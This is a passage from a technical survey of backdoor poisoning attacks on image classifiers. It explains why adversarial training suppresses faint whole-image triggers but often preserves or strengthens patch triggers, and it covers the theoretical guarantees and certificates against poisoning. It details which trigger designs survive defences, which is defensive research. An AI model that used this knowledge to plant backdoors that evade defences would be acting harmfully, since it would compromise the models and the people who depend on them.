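Their results for IAB allow a more direct comparison. On CIFAR-10 the filter removed nearly all the dirty-label IAB images, leaving about 130, or 0.32% of the filtered set. The filter keeps the images whose predictions are easiest to change with a small perturbation, so these were not a random sample of the poison. With this strong trigger, ordinary training on the filtered set still gave an ASR of 99.9%, while adversarial training gave 6.9%.

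The opposite happens with clean labels, where Weng and colleagues found that 500 poisoned images gave a much higher ASR under adversarial training than under ordinary training. Together, the results suggest that adversarial training lowers the amount of poison needed for a clean-label patch and raises it for a dirty-label patch. At a dirty-label rate of 10%, there is enough poison for both kinds of training, so the difference disappears. This interpretation combines separate studies, because no experiment has yet varied the rate for both kinds of labels with the same patch and network.

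The patch results in *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* only partly agree with this. Adversarial training suppressed the backdoor there at every poisoning rate, including high ones, but the task was much easier than CIFAR-10. After adversarial training on poisoned data, the network misclassified only 3% to 6% of clean test images, compared with about 16% for Zhao and Wressnegger's CIFAR-10 networks. A network that can learn the real classes this well while remaining robust may rely less on the trigger.

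Labels may also explain why SIN needed a larger budget than Blended. The original SIN attack left labels unchanged, and Gao and colleagues kept its settings. Weng and colleagues' clean-label watermark also became more effective at 8/255. Two triggers are too few to show that clean labels protect faint triggers in general, and both attacks differ from Blended in other ways.

### Random noise is much less effective

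Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because it searches for the worst perturbation of each image. If the perturbation only has to blur the trigger, random noise should work as well with almost no extra computation. Gao and colleagues tested this by adding Gaussian noise to images poisoned with Blended. For comparison, adversarial training at 4/255 gave an ASR of 4.56% and a clean accuracy of 87.17%.

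Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gave nearly the same clean accuracy, 86.92%, but an ASR of 56.86%. Weaker noise, at 0.05, gave an ASR of 88.82%. Stronger noise suppressed the trigger further, but at 0.2 the ASR was still 12.53% and clean accuracy had dropped to 79.38%. No noise level matched adversarial training on either measure without doing worse on the other.

The journal version has a simpler comparison, in which random noise moves every colour value up or down by exactly ε. Gao and colleagues found that random changes of 16 levels and worst-case changes of up to 4 levels gave about the same clean accuracy, 87%, but the ASR was 30.96% with the random changes and below 5% with the worst-case ones. The random changes were four times as large but suppressed the trigger much less, so the direction of the perturbation must matter.

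Geometry makes this unsurprising. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. Along any one fixed direction in that space, a random perturbation of ±ε per value typically moves the image by about ε. A perturbation that follows a direction spread evenly over all the values moves it by

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{3072} \approx 55\,\varepsilon.$$

Noise four times as large still falls far short of this. PGD uses the network's gradients, so it can find a direction that strongly affects the prediction, including one the network has learned from the trigger.

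Gao and colleagues also mixed the two kinds of perturbation. With $u$ as the adversarial perturbation and $v$ as the random one, the training image became

$$x' = x + \beta u + (1-\beta)v.$$

At β = 0.9, clean accuracy rose by one or two points and ASR hardly changed. At β = 0.6, the training no longer removed the backdoor in most of the cases tested, which included Blended and WaNet. A defender can therefore replace only a little of the worst-case perturbation with noise.

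The direction also matters for patches when training moves pixels. Gao and colleagues found that random movements left BadNets with an ASR of 44.98% and a clean accuracy of 83.68%, while worst-case movements reduced the ASR to 3.03% with a clean accuracy of 84.21%.

They also compared training on worst-case pixel movements with two common ways of varying training data. Mixup trains on weighted averages of two images and their labels, and cutmix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels to match. Both weakened clean-label BadNets but did poorly against the dirty-label version. Gao and colleagues conclude that adversarial perturbations work better than mixup augmentations. Their evidence is narrower here than on noise. It covers only BadNets and compares the augmentations only with training on moved pixels, so it leaves open how mixup and cutmix compare with L∞ training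 on a whole-image trigger.

### Attacks designed with adversarial perturbations

The attacks in the table were not designed to withstand adversarial training, so an attacker who expects it might do better. Gao and colleagues tried to build such an attack. They made small changes to 1% of the training images, kept the labels correct, and optimised the changes so that an adversarially trained network would respond to the trigger at test time. The trigger itself did not appear in the training data.

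The attack failed when the victim trained adversarially with a budget of 8/255. ASR was between 2.5% and 2.8%, whether the attacker could change each colour value by up to 4, 8 or 16 levels. Ordinary mistakes alone would produce about 1.7%. This is only moderate evidence that adversarial training is hard to defeat, because the attack was not very strong against ordinary training either, with an ASR of 1.7%, 25.1% and 48.7% at the three limits. Gao and colleagues suspect that the optimisation problem was too hard for their method to solve well.

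A newer attack, from *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), uses a faint adversarial perturbation as a whole-image trigger. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, adversarial training lowered its ASR only from 98.0% to 89.7%, even though it raised robust accuracy from 3.8% to 62.2%. Xu and colleagues write that adversarial training does not lower the ASR, but this overstates the result, because on another network, DenseNet-121, the ASR fell from 81.1% to 64.3%. All of these figures are still far above those for Blended, SSBA or WaNet, so a faint, whole-image trigger does not always fail.

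This attack differs from the others in two ways that limit the comparison. The attacker controls the training process as well as the data, which a defender who trains the model would not normally allow. According to Xu and colleagues, the trigger also carries information about what the target class looks like, whereas a Hello Kitty picture is unrelated to its target class. A robust network may therefore respond to this trigger for a reason that doesn't apply to the others.

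Zhao and Wressnegger also ran their full defence on VGG16, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet-121, which are convolutional networks like the ResNets in the main experiments. The ASR of the three faint triggers stayed below 5% on each. Xu and colleagues also attacked vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small tiles, and reached an ASR above 89% before any defence. They tested those models only against defences that fine-tune an already trained network, so it is unclear whether adversarial training separates strong and faint triggers in the same way on a transformer.

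## Why robust models pick up some triggers and ignore others

The main explanation for why adversarial training affects patches and faint triggers differently is that a trigger is one more cue a network can use to classify an image. Adversarial training discourages cues that a small perturbation can reverse, so whether a network learns a trigger depends on how well the trigger survives perturbation and on which other cues are left. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) made the distinction between robust and non-robust cues precise in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, and Weng and colleagues applied it to backdoors.

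### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues consider a task with two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0.$$

It is a robust feature if it still agrees with the label after an adversary has made the worst change δ that a perturbation set Δ allows:

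$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

A non-robust feature is useful on unaltered images but fails the robustness condition even at γ = 0, so an adversary can make its correlation with the correct label negative. A faint texture that occurs more often in photographs of birds could be such a feature. Ordinary training uses both robust and non-robust features because both reduce the error.

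Poisoning makes a trigger useful. Let "bird" be +1 and the other nine CIFAR-10 classes −1, and let $f$ detect whether the corner checkerboard is present. In a clean-label attack that adds the checkerboard to 1% of the training images, all of them real birds, $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ is about 0.18. The value is the same in a dirty-label attack that adds the checkerboard to as many images from other classes and relabels them "bird". Yet the two attacks behave very differently in practice. The definition misses this difference because it scores each feature on its own, while a network learns features in competition with each other. The bird in a clean-label image already accounts for the label, whereas the original content of a dirty-label image, such as a truck, conflicts with it.

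Whether a feature is robust also depends on the perturbation set. Gao and colleagues found that training on small pixel movements removed the checkerboard but left Blended with an ASR of about 80%, the reverse of the usual result for L∞ training. They suggest that moving pixels easily distorts the checkerboard patch. A slight movement scrambles its 3×3 pattern of alternating black and white but barely changes Blended's large, faint picture. The checkerboard is therefore robust to small changes in brightness but not to small movements, while the opposite is true of the Blended picture.

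### The explanation and its critics

Weng and colleagues argue that an adversarially trained network relies more on robust features, and that a patch trigger is a robust feature that the attacker has made a strong predictor of the target class. A NeurIPS reviewer of their paper described the mechanism similarly, writing that robust training makes other features useless, so the network is even more likely to pick up the trigger.

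The paper's direct evidence is a set of saliency maps, which show how strongly a network's prediction responds to each pixel. Weng and colleagues computed them for one clean and one poisoned ImageNet photograph, using a normally trained network and an adversarially trained one. They concluded that the adversarially trained network relies more on high-level features that match what people see. Earlier work reported the same for robust networks in general, so the maps are believable, but two photographs can't show that this reliance causes the rise in ASR.

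A reviewer raised this objection and kept it after the authors replied, noting that the explanation was "only based on an image example". The reviewer asked for a more formal analysis, even a linear approximation, and wondered whether smoothness might be the real cause. Adversarial training makes a network's output change less steeply with its input, and smoother networks may learn triggers more readily.

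Tests of Lipschitz regularisation, which penalises steepness directly, were inconclusive. Without adversarial training, the penalty lowered the patch's ASR on MNIST from 17.2% to 5.7% but raised it on CIFAR-10 from 64.1% to 75.6%. Neither network became robust to adversarial examples, so the penalty may have been too weak to test the idea.

The meta-review suggests that the finding concerns which features robust models use, not a general trade-off. This keeps the explanation but narrows the claim. If it is right, adversarial training should weaken a trigger that supplies a non-robust feature. The channel trigger, which removes the blue from part of the image, seems to be a counterexample, because Weng and colleagues call it non-robust but adversarial training strengthened it.

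The conflict seems to come from two meanings of "non-robust". Weng and colleagues call the channel trigger non-robust "from the human perspective" because it lies in pixel-level detail that people hardly notice. The formal definition by Ilyas and colleagues does not depend on what people notice. Removing a blue value of 128 changes it by 16 times the training budget of 8 levels, so PGD cannot undo the change. The channel trigger is therefore probably robust by the formal definition, and its rise fits the explanation. However, the rise counts against the narrower idea that robust networks learn only high-level features.

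### Measuring which triggers survive perturbation

Zhao and Wressnegger provide broader evidence. They trained a ResNet-18 normally on poisoned CIFAR-10, then perturbed the training images to change the network's predictions, using a multi-step method similar to PGD. With a budget of 2/255 and five steps, the perturbations easily raised the loss on images poisoned with Blended, SSBA or WaNet. But most images with a BadNets, Trojan, CLB or IAB trigger kept their prediction, and more steps did not help against these strong triggers.

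The triggers that survived perturbation in a normally trained network are the same ones that adversarial training fails to remove. This match covers seven attacks and thousands of poisoned images, so it supports the feature explanation much better than the saliency maps do. It does not show that robustness is the cause, because ordinary training also learns BadNets and Trojan from less poison than Blended and WaNet. Strong patches are easier to learn in general, and a network that has learned a trigger thoroughly will also be harder to move away from the target class.

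Zhao and Wressnegger point to a further clue in the work of Weng and colleagues. Neural Cleanse, a defence applied after training, searches for a small pattern that sends images to one class, then fine-tunes the network to ignore it. It has trouble reconstructing complex triggers from normally trained networks. With a complex watermark on CIFAR-10, it lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 99.7% to 39.3% in a normally trained network and from 92.7% to 1.2% in an adversarially trained one. On ImageNet, the ASR fell from 96.3% to 39.8% in the normally trained network and from 49.7% to 4.0% in the adversarially trained one. The pattern recovered from the adversarially trained ImageNet network also partly resembled the real trigger.

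Zhao and Wressnegger infer that adversarial training makes a network memorise the trigger as a robust feature. That would explain why the search works, because a robust network's output depends more on visible structure and less on scattered pixel changes that could mislead the search. However, Weng and colleagues used dirty labels for the normally trained networks and clean labels for the robust ones, so the labels may account for part of the difference.

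### A linear illustration

A simple calculation shows why the strength of a trigger at each pixel matters so much. It is an illustration, not a model of a real network. Suppose a detector looks only at the $k$ colour values that the trigger changes and gives them all equal weight:

$$s(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i\, x_i .$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is +1 where the trigger makes the value brighter and −1 where it makes it darker. If the trigger changes each value by $\bar d$ on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, it raises the score by $k\bar d$. An L∞ adversary can push every value back by ε, which lowers the score by $k\varepsilon$. The fraction of the signal that the adversary removes is

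$$\frac{k\varepsilon}{k\bar d} = \frac{\varepsilon}{\bar d}.$$

The fraction of a trigger's signal that an adversarial perturbation can remove depends on the trigger's mean change per pixel, regardless of how many pixels it covers. At the usual budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, a black-and-white patch with a mean change of 0.5 loses only about 6% of its signal. A Blended trigger with a mean change of 0.03 loses all of it. An opacity of 0.1 produces that mean change if the Hello Kitty picture differs from a typical image by 0.3 on average.

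This calculation covers only the poisoned images, but adversarial training perturbs the clean ones too. If a high score counts towards "bird", the worst perturbation of a clean truck may add a faint copy of the trigger, and training then pairs that copy with the label "truck". The adversary can lower the score of a triggered image by $k\varepsilon$ and raise that of a clean image by the same amount. A detector with a threshold halfway between the two can therefore tell them apart only while

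$$2\varepsilon < \bar d .$$

Zhao and Wressnegger describe a finding by Mu and colleagues that supports this step. A backdoored network's predictions on adversarial examples cluster in the backdoor's target class, while a clean network's predictions spread across all classes. So perturbing a clean image seems to push it towards the trigger.

The stricter condition also fits the measured effect of opacity better. Under this condition, the detector for the assumed picture fails at a budget of 3.8/255 for an opacity of 0.1, 5.7/255 for 0.15 and 7.7/255 for 0.2. Gao and colleagues suppressed Blended with a budget of 4/255, where the simple fraction would leave about half of the signal. When they varied the opacity at a budget of 8/255, more of the backdoor remained at 0.2, where the calculated limit is close to the budget. The exact agreement is partly luck, because the calculated limits depend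 on the assumed difference of 0.3.

Other results show how little of a real network the example captures. With an L2 budget $b$, an adversary can lower the score by at most $b\sqrt{k}$, so the trigger loses the fraction

$$\frac{b}{\bar d\,\sqrt{k}} .$$

At a budget of 128/255, this is about 19% for a 3×3 patch and 30% for the Blended trigger. Both detectors still work even if we double these figures to allow for the clean images. Yet Gao and colleagues suppressed the Blended trigger at that budget.

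The example also leaves out the natural variation between images. A faint trigger is small compared with the ordinary differences in brightness at any one pixel, so a network has to combine many pixels to detect it, and losing part of the signal may hide it. By contrast, a black-and-white patch stands out at each pixel. The example also assumes that the trigger is unrelated to the target class, which is not true of Xu and colleagues' adversarial trigger.

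### Why adversarial training can raise the attack success rate

In the linear example, adversarial training can only weaken a trigger, so a patch that keeps 94% of its signal should work about as well as before. But the clean-label patches of Weng and colleagues worked far better after adversarial training, and the loss of competing features must explain the difference.

Suppose that brittle natural cues provide 8 units of evidence for "bird" in a clean-label image, sturdy natural cues provide 2 units and the patch provides 2. The patch then makes up 17% of the evidence. If adversarial training removes the brittle cues and 6% of the patch's signal, the patch makes up about 48%. This invented example shows how a trigger can become more important to a network even though its own signal shrinks slightly. Removing brittle cues also helps the attacker at test time. To make the network classify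 a truck as a "bird", the patch has to outweigh the evidence for "truck", and a robust network draws that evidence from fewer cues.

The label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues works similarly, because its perturbations also make the natural features of each poisoned bird image less useful. Adversarial training may have the same effect, since it perturbs the poisoned images at every update, while a strong patch survives. Weng and colleagues note that the perturbations in the label-consistent attack look like adversarial ones, but stay fixed throughout training and don't make the network robust. They don't use this resemblance to explain the rise in ASR, so that explanation is an inference.

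Dirty-label poisoning should then behave differently. When a truck with a patch is labeled "bird", PGD perturbs the image to make the network's probability for "bird" as low as possible, for example by strengthening the evidence for "truck". The trigger has to outweigh more evidence against "bird" than under ordinary training, which may be why Zhao and Wressnegger could suppress dirty-label patches at low poisoning rates.

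An experiment could test the analogy by comparing ordinary and adversarial training on data poisoned with the same clean-label patch, with and without the fixed perturbations of Turner and colleagues. If the analogy is right, adversarial training should raise the ASR much less when the perturbations have already made the natural features hard to use. The poisoning rate would need to be low so that the ASR has room to rise in both cases.

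### The collapse at a large budget

The clean-label checkerboard failed at 16/255 in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and neither the linear example nor the competition between features explains why. A patch with a mean change of 0.5 loses only about 13% of its signal at that budget, and the threshold detector would keep working up to about 64/255. Stronger training should also remove more of the competing natural features, which ought to help the patch.

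This may be because the poison was only 250 images. A network that struggles to fit the main classes, as this one did at 16/255, may never learn a pattern that appears in so few examples, however robust the pattern is. Training at 16/255 with increasing amounts of poison would show whether the network then learns the patch.

### Trigger-like patterns in robust models without poison

Models can have backdoors even when nobody poisoned their training data. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports 315 of these "natural backdoors", fixed changes that send many different inputs to one wrong class, in 56 models downloaded from the internet. In one ImageNet network, a patch of about 22×22 pixels, or 0.9% of the image, sent 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to the chosen class.

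Tao and colleagues then examined five ResNet-50 networks adversarially trained on ImageNet with different L2 budgets. They used one search for patches and another for style-like changes to the whole image. They counted a pattern as a valid backdoor only if it was no larger than a limit taken from planted triggers of the same type.

At small budgets, the search kept finding valid patches with an ASR above 70%. At a budget of 5.0, the patch it found was much larger than the limit, but the network's clean accuracy was only 56.13%, compared with 75.80% for an ordinary network. The ASR of the style-like changes did not rise or fall steadily with the budget. It fell to 20.00% at a budget of 1.0, where clean accuracy was 70.43%, but at 3.0 the search found a valid change with an ASR of 60.00%.

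At the largest budget, natural patches became larger or less effective. If adversarial training made networks more sensitive to patches in general, they should have become smaller or more effective as the budget grew. The rise that Weng and colleagues measured therefore seems to come from what a robust network learns from poisoned data, as the feature explanation also implies. The evidence is limited to one type of network, and a failed search does not prove that no small patch exists.

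Tao and colleagues trace natural backdoors mainly to the dataset. Patterns built to work on three CIFAR-10 networks mostly kept an ASR above 70% on networks with other designs, which suggests that the networks learned similar low-level features from the same images. Retraining one CIFAR-10 network on patches generated during training lowered the ASR of natural patches from 94.99% to 26.93% and clean accuracy from 93.07% to 91.04%. Whether a patch-like feature survives training therefore depends heavily on whether the training perturbations include patches.

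### Catastrophic overfitting as a kind of backdoor

Fast adversarial training saves computation by using a single-step attack such as FGSM instead of PGD. It sometimes ends in catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly becomes very accurate against the single-step attack but loses its robustness to stronger ones. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* that when this happens, the network has learned to treat the training perturbation as a backdoor trigger.

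In their CIFAR-10 experiments with a ResNet-18 and a budget of 16/255, the failure appeared in the 13th pass through the data. The table compares the most robust network saved during that run, the final network from the same run, and the final network from a run with a penalty described below.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy against FGSM | Accuracy against 10-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most robust saved network | 54.69% | 34.31% | 26.01% |
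| Final network | 80.80% | 76.62% | 0.00% |
| Final network, with the penalty | 73.34% | 44.15% | 33.99% |

Under the proposed mechanism, an FGSM perturbation can carry information about an image's correct label because FGSM uses that label to compute it. If the perturbations for birds have something in common, the network can use it as a shortcut to the answer "bird" without classifying the perturbed bird itself. PGD's perturbations are different and lack this shortcut, so the network fails on them.

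To test this, Zhao and colleagues kept a running average of the perturbations for each class and penalized new perturbations that came close to it. This prevented catastrophic overfitting on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Fine-tuning all the weights of an overfitted network on clean images for one epoch, a standard backdoor repair, restored its robustness, although Zhao and colleagues report that the problem tends to return. Overfitted networks also contained individual weights far from their layer's average, and penalizing these outliers kept training stable in all three runs.

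These results make the comparison plausible but don't establish that a trigger causes the failure. Two earlier remedies in their tests, ZeroGrad and NuAT, also kept training stable in all three runs without targeting a trigger, so the class-average penalty might work just by making the perturbations more varied. There is also evidence against a strong shared trigger. After overfitting, the main patterns in the perturbations for different classes overlapped almost completely, and Zhao and colleagues conclude from this that the class-specific part is small.

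Their explanation of why PGD training avoids the problem is even weaker. They argue that FGSM's single step restricts the directions a perturbation can take. A shared trigger should make perturbations of the same class more alike, but their measurements showed less similarity under FGSM training than under PGD training. Only the network's predictions were more uniform under FGSM.

Catastrophic overfitting also differs from a planted backdoor because the FGSM perturbation helps the network give the correct answer, while a planted trigger sends inputs from other classes to a target the attacker chose. The network then misleadingly appears robust when developers test it with the attack used in training. On this account, the FGSM perturbations create the cue, whereas a patch survives adversarial training because it is too strong for the perturbations to remove. A stronger inner attack such as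 PGD therefore avoids catastrophic overfitting but leaves the patch in place.

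## What theory guarantees about robust training on poisoned data

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) proves that, for two-class classification under strict assumptions, adversarial training on poisoned data either produces a model without the backdoor or reveals that the data are poisoned. The paper also explains why ordinary training allows a backdoor.

### Spare capacity

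In this setting, the learner has a fixed class of classifiers $\mathcal{H}$, such as all linear ones, and picks one that makes the fewest errors on the training data. One member of $\mathcal{H}$, $h^*$, labels every input correctly. The attacker takes random examples of one class, adds a trigger that doesn't change their correct label, relabels them as the other class and puts them in the training set. Because the attacker relabels the examples, the theory covers only dirty-label poisoning.

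A backdoor needs a classifier that agrees with $h^*$ on ordinary data but gives triggered inputs the attacker's label. Memorisation capacity measures how much room $\mathcal{H}$ has for such a classifier. It is the largest number $k$ of disjoint, non-empty sets of inputs $X_1,\dots,X_k$ for which, whatever labels $b_1,\dots,b_k$ someone chooses, $\mathcal{H}$ contains a classifier $\hat h$ with

$$\hat h(x)=b_i \ \text{ for all } x\in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\hat h(x)=h^*(x)\big]=1 .$$

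Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of ordinary data. Ordinary data fall in these sets with probability zero, so a classifier can label points in the sets in any way without losing accuracy.

A small example shows how a backdoor uses this freedom. Suppose each input has two coordinates, and the second is always 0 in ordinary data. The first lies between 2 and 5 for the positive class and between −5 and −2 for the negative class. A linear classifier with weights (1, 0) is always right on ordinary data, and so is one with weights (1, 10), because the second weight multiplies zero. The attacker's trigger sets the second coordinate to 1. The classifier with weights (1, 10) correctly gives the ordinary point (−3, 0) a score of −3, but it gives the triggered point (−3, 1) a score of 7 and classifies it as positive. If ordinary data varied in both coordinates, the larger second weight would cause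 errors on the training data.

Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor is possible exactly when the capacity, counted over sets of triggered inputs, is at least one. With a capacity of $k$, the attacker can plant $k$ backdoors at once. The number of poisoned examples that suffices is of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}}\Big(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\Big),$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail, δ is the probability that the whole attack fails, and the VC dimension, $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})$, is a standard measure of how flexible the class is. The number of clean examples does not appear. An attacker can therefore succeed with a vanishing share of a large dataset, as long as the absolute number of poisoned examples is high enough.

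For linear classifiers in $d$ dimensions, with data confined to an $s$-dimensional subspace, the capacity is at least $d-s$. If $d$ is much larger than $s$, a random direction works as a trigger, so the attacker does not need to know which subspace contains the data. Image classifiers plausibly have a lot of spare capacity too, but Manoj and Blum calculate it only for simpler kinds of classifier.

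### How robust training reveals poison

Requiring robustness uses up the spare capacity. In the two-coordinate example, suppose the classifier must keep its prediction when an input moves by a distance of up to 1. The weights (1, 0) meet this requirement. The weights (1, 10) don't, because moving (−3, 0) by 1 in the second coordinate gives the triggered point (−3, 1), which they classify as positive. No classifier can robustly classify (−3, 0) as negative and also fit the poisoned label at (−3, 1).

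Manoj and Blum turn this conflict into a test. They define the robust loss of a classifier $h$ on a dataset $S$ as the share of examples that it gets wrong under at least one allowed change:

$$\mathcal{L}(h,S)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim S}\Big[\sup_{T\in\mathcal{F}}\mathbf{1}\{h(T(x))\neq y\}\Big].$$

The set $\mathcal{F}$ contains every allowed change $T$, including no change at all. The learner finds the classifier with the lowest robust loss on the training data, accepts it if that loss is below a small threshold, and otherwise rejects the data as corrupted. With high probability, the learner then has either a classifier without a working backdoor or a warning. The theorem needs all of these assumptions:

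- There are two classes, and each makes up at least a fiftieth of the ordinary data.
- The class $\mathcal{H}$ contains the true classifier $h^*$, and no allowed change alters the correct label of ordinary data. Clean data therefore have a robust loss of zero under $h^*$.
- The learner knows the attacker's set of possible triggers and trains against exactly that set.
- The learner can calculate the robust loss and find its true minimum. For many classes, including neural networks, nobody knows how to do this efficiently.
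- The robust losses of the classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ have a finite VC dimension, which does not follow from a finite VC dimension of $\mathcal{H}$ itself.
- The clean part of the training set is large enough for robust loss on it to predict robust loss on new data. The required size grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, where ε is the robust loss the learner will tolerate.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that much of the training data is poisoned and a classifier still has almost no robust loss on it. With enough clean data, the classifier must also be robust on new inputs, so it gives a new triggered input its correct label. But it has also fitted the poisoned examples, so it gives that input the attacker's label, and it can't give the same input both labels. If little of the data is poisoned, the loss may stay below the threshold, but the accepted classifier is then robust on new data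 and the trigger fails.

The assumption of zero robust loss on clean data is the hardest to meet in practice. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks misclassify about half of all test images under attack, even without poisoning. If robust loss is also high on clean training data, a defender can't treat a high loss as a sign of poisoning without knowing what loss to expect from clean data.

### The MNIST experiment

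Manoj and Blum tested the idea on MNIST's handwritten digits, partly because a network can become fairly robust on the clean dataset. Their trigger was a faint "X" in the top-left corner that changed each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They stamped it on digits from other classes and relabelled those digits as the target class. They trained a small convolutional network for two passes through the data, either normally or with 40-step PGD at an L∞ budget of 0.3, so the trigger lay inside the perturbation set.

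The table gives the results for target digit 0. The robust training error is the share of training images, poisoned ones included, that the adversarially trained network got wrong under attack. The third column is calculated by assuming that the network gets every poisoned image wrong and keeps its usual 9% error on the others.

| Poisoned share | Robust training error | Calculated error | ASR, ordinary training | ASR, PGD training | Clean test error, PGD training |
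|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9% | 9% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 5% | 13% | 14% | 100% | 0% | 3% |
| 15% | 24% | 23% | 100% | 1% | 3% |
| 20% | 27% | 27% | 100% | 0% | 3% |
| 30% | 41% | 36% | 100% | 5% | 6% |

The measured error follows the calculation closely up to 20%, as the theory predicts for a network that does not learn the poisoned labels. After PGD training, the ASR never exceeded 6% for any of the ten target digits. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science*, the thesis discussed earlier, reports matching figures, so the two should count as one experiment.

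The warning from robust training error was weak at 5% poison, but the backdoor failed at that level. The error was only four points above the clean value, and Manoj and Blum estimated each figure from 5,000 images, with a sampling error of up to about two points. At 30% poison, where a trace of the backdoor survived, the error was more than four times the clean value. Ordinary training gives no such warning, because its robust training error was 100% with or without poison.

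The experiment illustrates the theorem but does not meet its conditions. MNIST has ten classes, PGD only approximates the worst change, and Manoj and Blum note that they may not have had enough data for the guarantee to apply.

### Why the two MNIST results differ

Weng and colleagues also used MNIST, but adversarial training raised their ASR. The experiments differ mainly in labels and trigger strength.

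| | Manoj and Blum | Weng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of poisoned images | wrong | correct |
| Trigger | "X" in the top-left corner | 3×3 pattern in the bottom-right corner |
| Largest change to a pixel | at most 0.3 | more than 0.4 (inferred) |
| PGD budget and steps | 0.3, 40 steps | 0.3, 10 steps |
| Poisoned share | 5% to 30% | 5% |
| ASR, ordinary → PGD training | 100% → at most 6% | 17.2% → 67.2% |

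Weng and colleagues show their trigger in a picture without giving pixel values, but their IBP experiment gives a lower bound on its strength. The trigger overturned most of the predictions certified at a budget of 0.4, so it must have changed some pixels by more than 0.4. If they used the same pattern throughout, it also exceeded the PGD budget of 0.3.

Trigger strength alone could explain why the backdoor survived in one experiment and not in the other. If a trigger lies inside the perturbation set, it can only fool a model on images where the model is not robust:

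$$\mathrm{ASR}\ \le\ \text{robust error on images outside the target class}.$$

The bound holds whatever labels the attacker used. Weng and colleagues' PGD-trained network had a robust error of 6.6%, so a trigger within the budget could have succeeded on at most about 7% of non-target images, unless PGD had missed many harmful changes. The bound does not apply to triggers outside the perturbation set. Robust networks can learn these even when the poisoned images are wrongly labelled, as they did with Zhao and Wressnegger's dirty-label patches on CIFAR-10.

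Correctly labelled poison doesn't conflict with robustness, because the true classifier fits it perfectly, so the robust loss doesn't reveal the poisoning. Correct labels also left the attack success rate (ASR) room to rise.

Neither paper varied one factor at a time. A direct test would put the faint "X" on correctly labelled digits and the strong pattern on wrongly labelled ones. The bound implies that the faint "X" would fail with correct labels too, if the network is robust.

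The theory gives a sufficient but not necessary condition for suppressing triggers. Blended triggers can be several times larger than the perturbation budget used in training and still fail, which the theorem does not explain.

### Filtering and robust learning

Manoj and Blum compare two tasks for a learner that knows its training data are poisoned but not which examples are. In backdoor filtering, the learner must remove enough poisoned examples that robust training on the rest produces a classifier that works on new inputs. In robust generalisation, the learner can use any method to produce a classifier that resists every allowed trigger on new inputs. Manoj and Blum prove that an algorithm for either task can be turned into an algorithm for the other.

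Suppose at most a third of the data is poisoned, and a filter keeps nearly all the clean examples and leaves a set that some classifier can fit robustly. Then minimising the robust loss on that set gives a classifier that is robust on new data.

The other direction builds a filter out of a robust learner. The filter splits the training set randomly into halves, trains a robust classifier on each half, and uses each classifier to check the labels in the other half. It removes any example whose label differs from the classifier's prediction. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 examples are poisoned and the robust classifiers are wrong 1% of the time. The filter should remove about 990 of the poisoned examples, whose labels are wrong, and about 90 of the 9,000 clean ones, leaving about 10 poisoned examples.

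The equivalence is only nearly exact because the second construction needs a learner that tolerates twice the share of poisoned data actually present, and the proof covers poisoned shares only up to a sixth. The equivalence also concerns how much data the tasks need. They need comparable computation only if the learner can minimise the robust loss efficiently, which is possible for some linear classifiers.

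Manoj and Blum conclude that any successful robust learner must be able to find the poison, at least indirectly. This conclusion again depends on the poisoned examples having wrong labels. If an image of a bird carries a trigger but is correctly labelled, a robust classifier would agree with the label, so a filter that removes examples the classifier disagrees with would keep the image.

### Certificates for poisoned training data

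A certificate of test-time robustness, such as the one from IBP, applies to a model with fixed parameters, but poisoning changes those parameters before anyone computes the certificate. If a backdoored network classifies a truck as a bird when the picture contains a checkerboard trigger, a certificate can correctly guarantee that the label stays "bird" under small changes to that picture.

A certificate against poisoning has to treat the prediction as a function of both the input and the training set. *RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) provides one by extending randomised smoothing, which normally adds random noise to test images. It adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every training image, trains a network on the noisy images, and repeats this up to 1,000 times. The networks then vote on each test input.

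Suppose the attacker adds a change $\delta_i$ to training image $i$, and write Δ for all these changes together. Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the probability that a network trained this way votes for the leading class on a triggered input, and $p_B$ an upper bound for the runner-up. Weber and colleagues prove that training without the changes would give the same prediction if

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i}\|\delta_i\|_2^2}\;<\;\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

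where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If the attacker adds the same trigger δ to $r$ images, the condition becomes

$$\|\delta\|_2\;<\;\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt r}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

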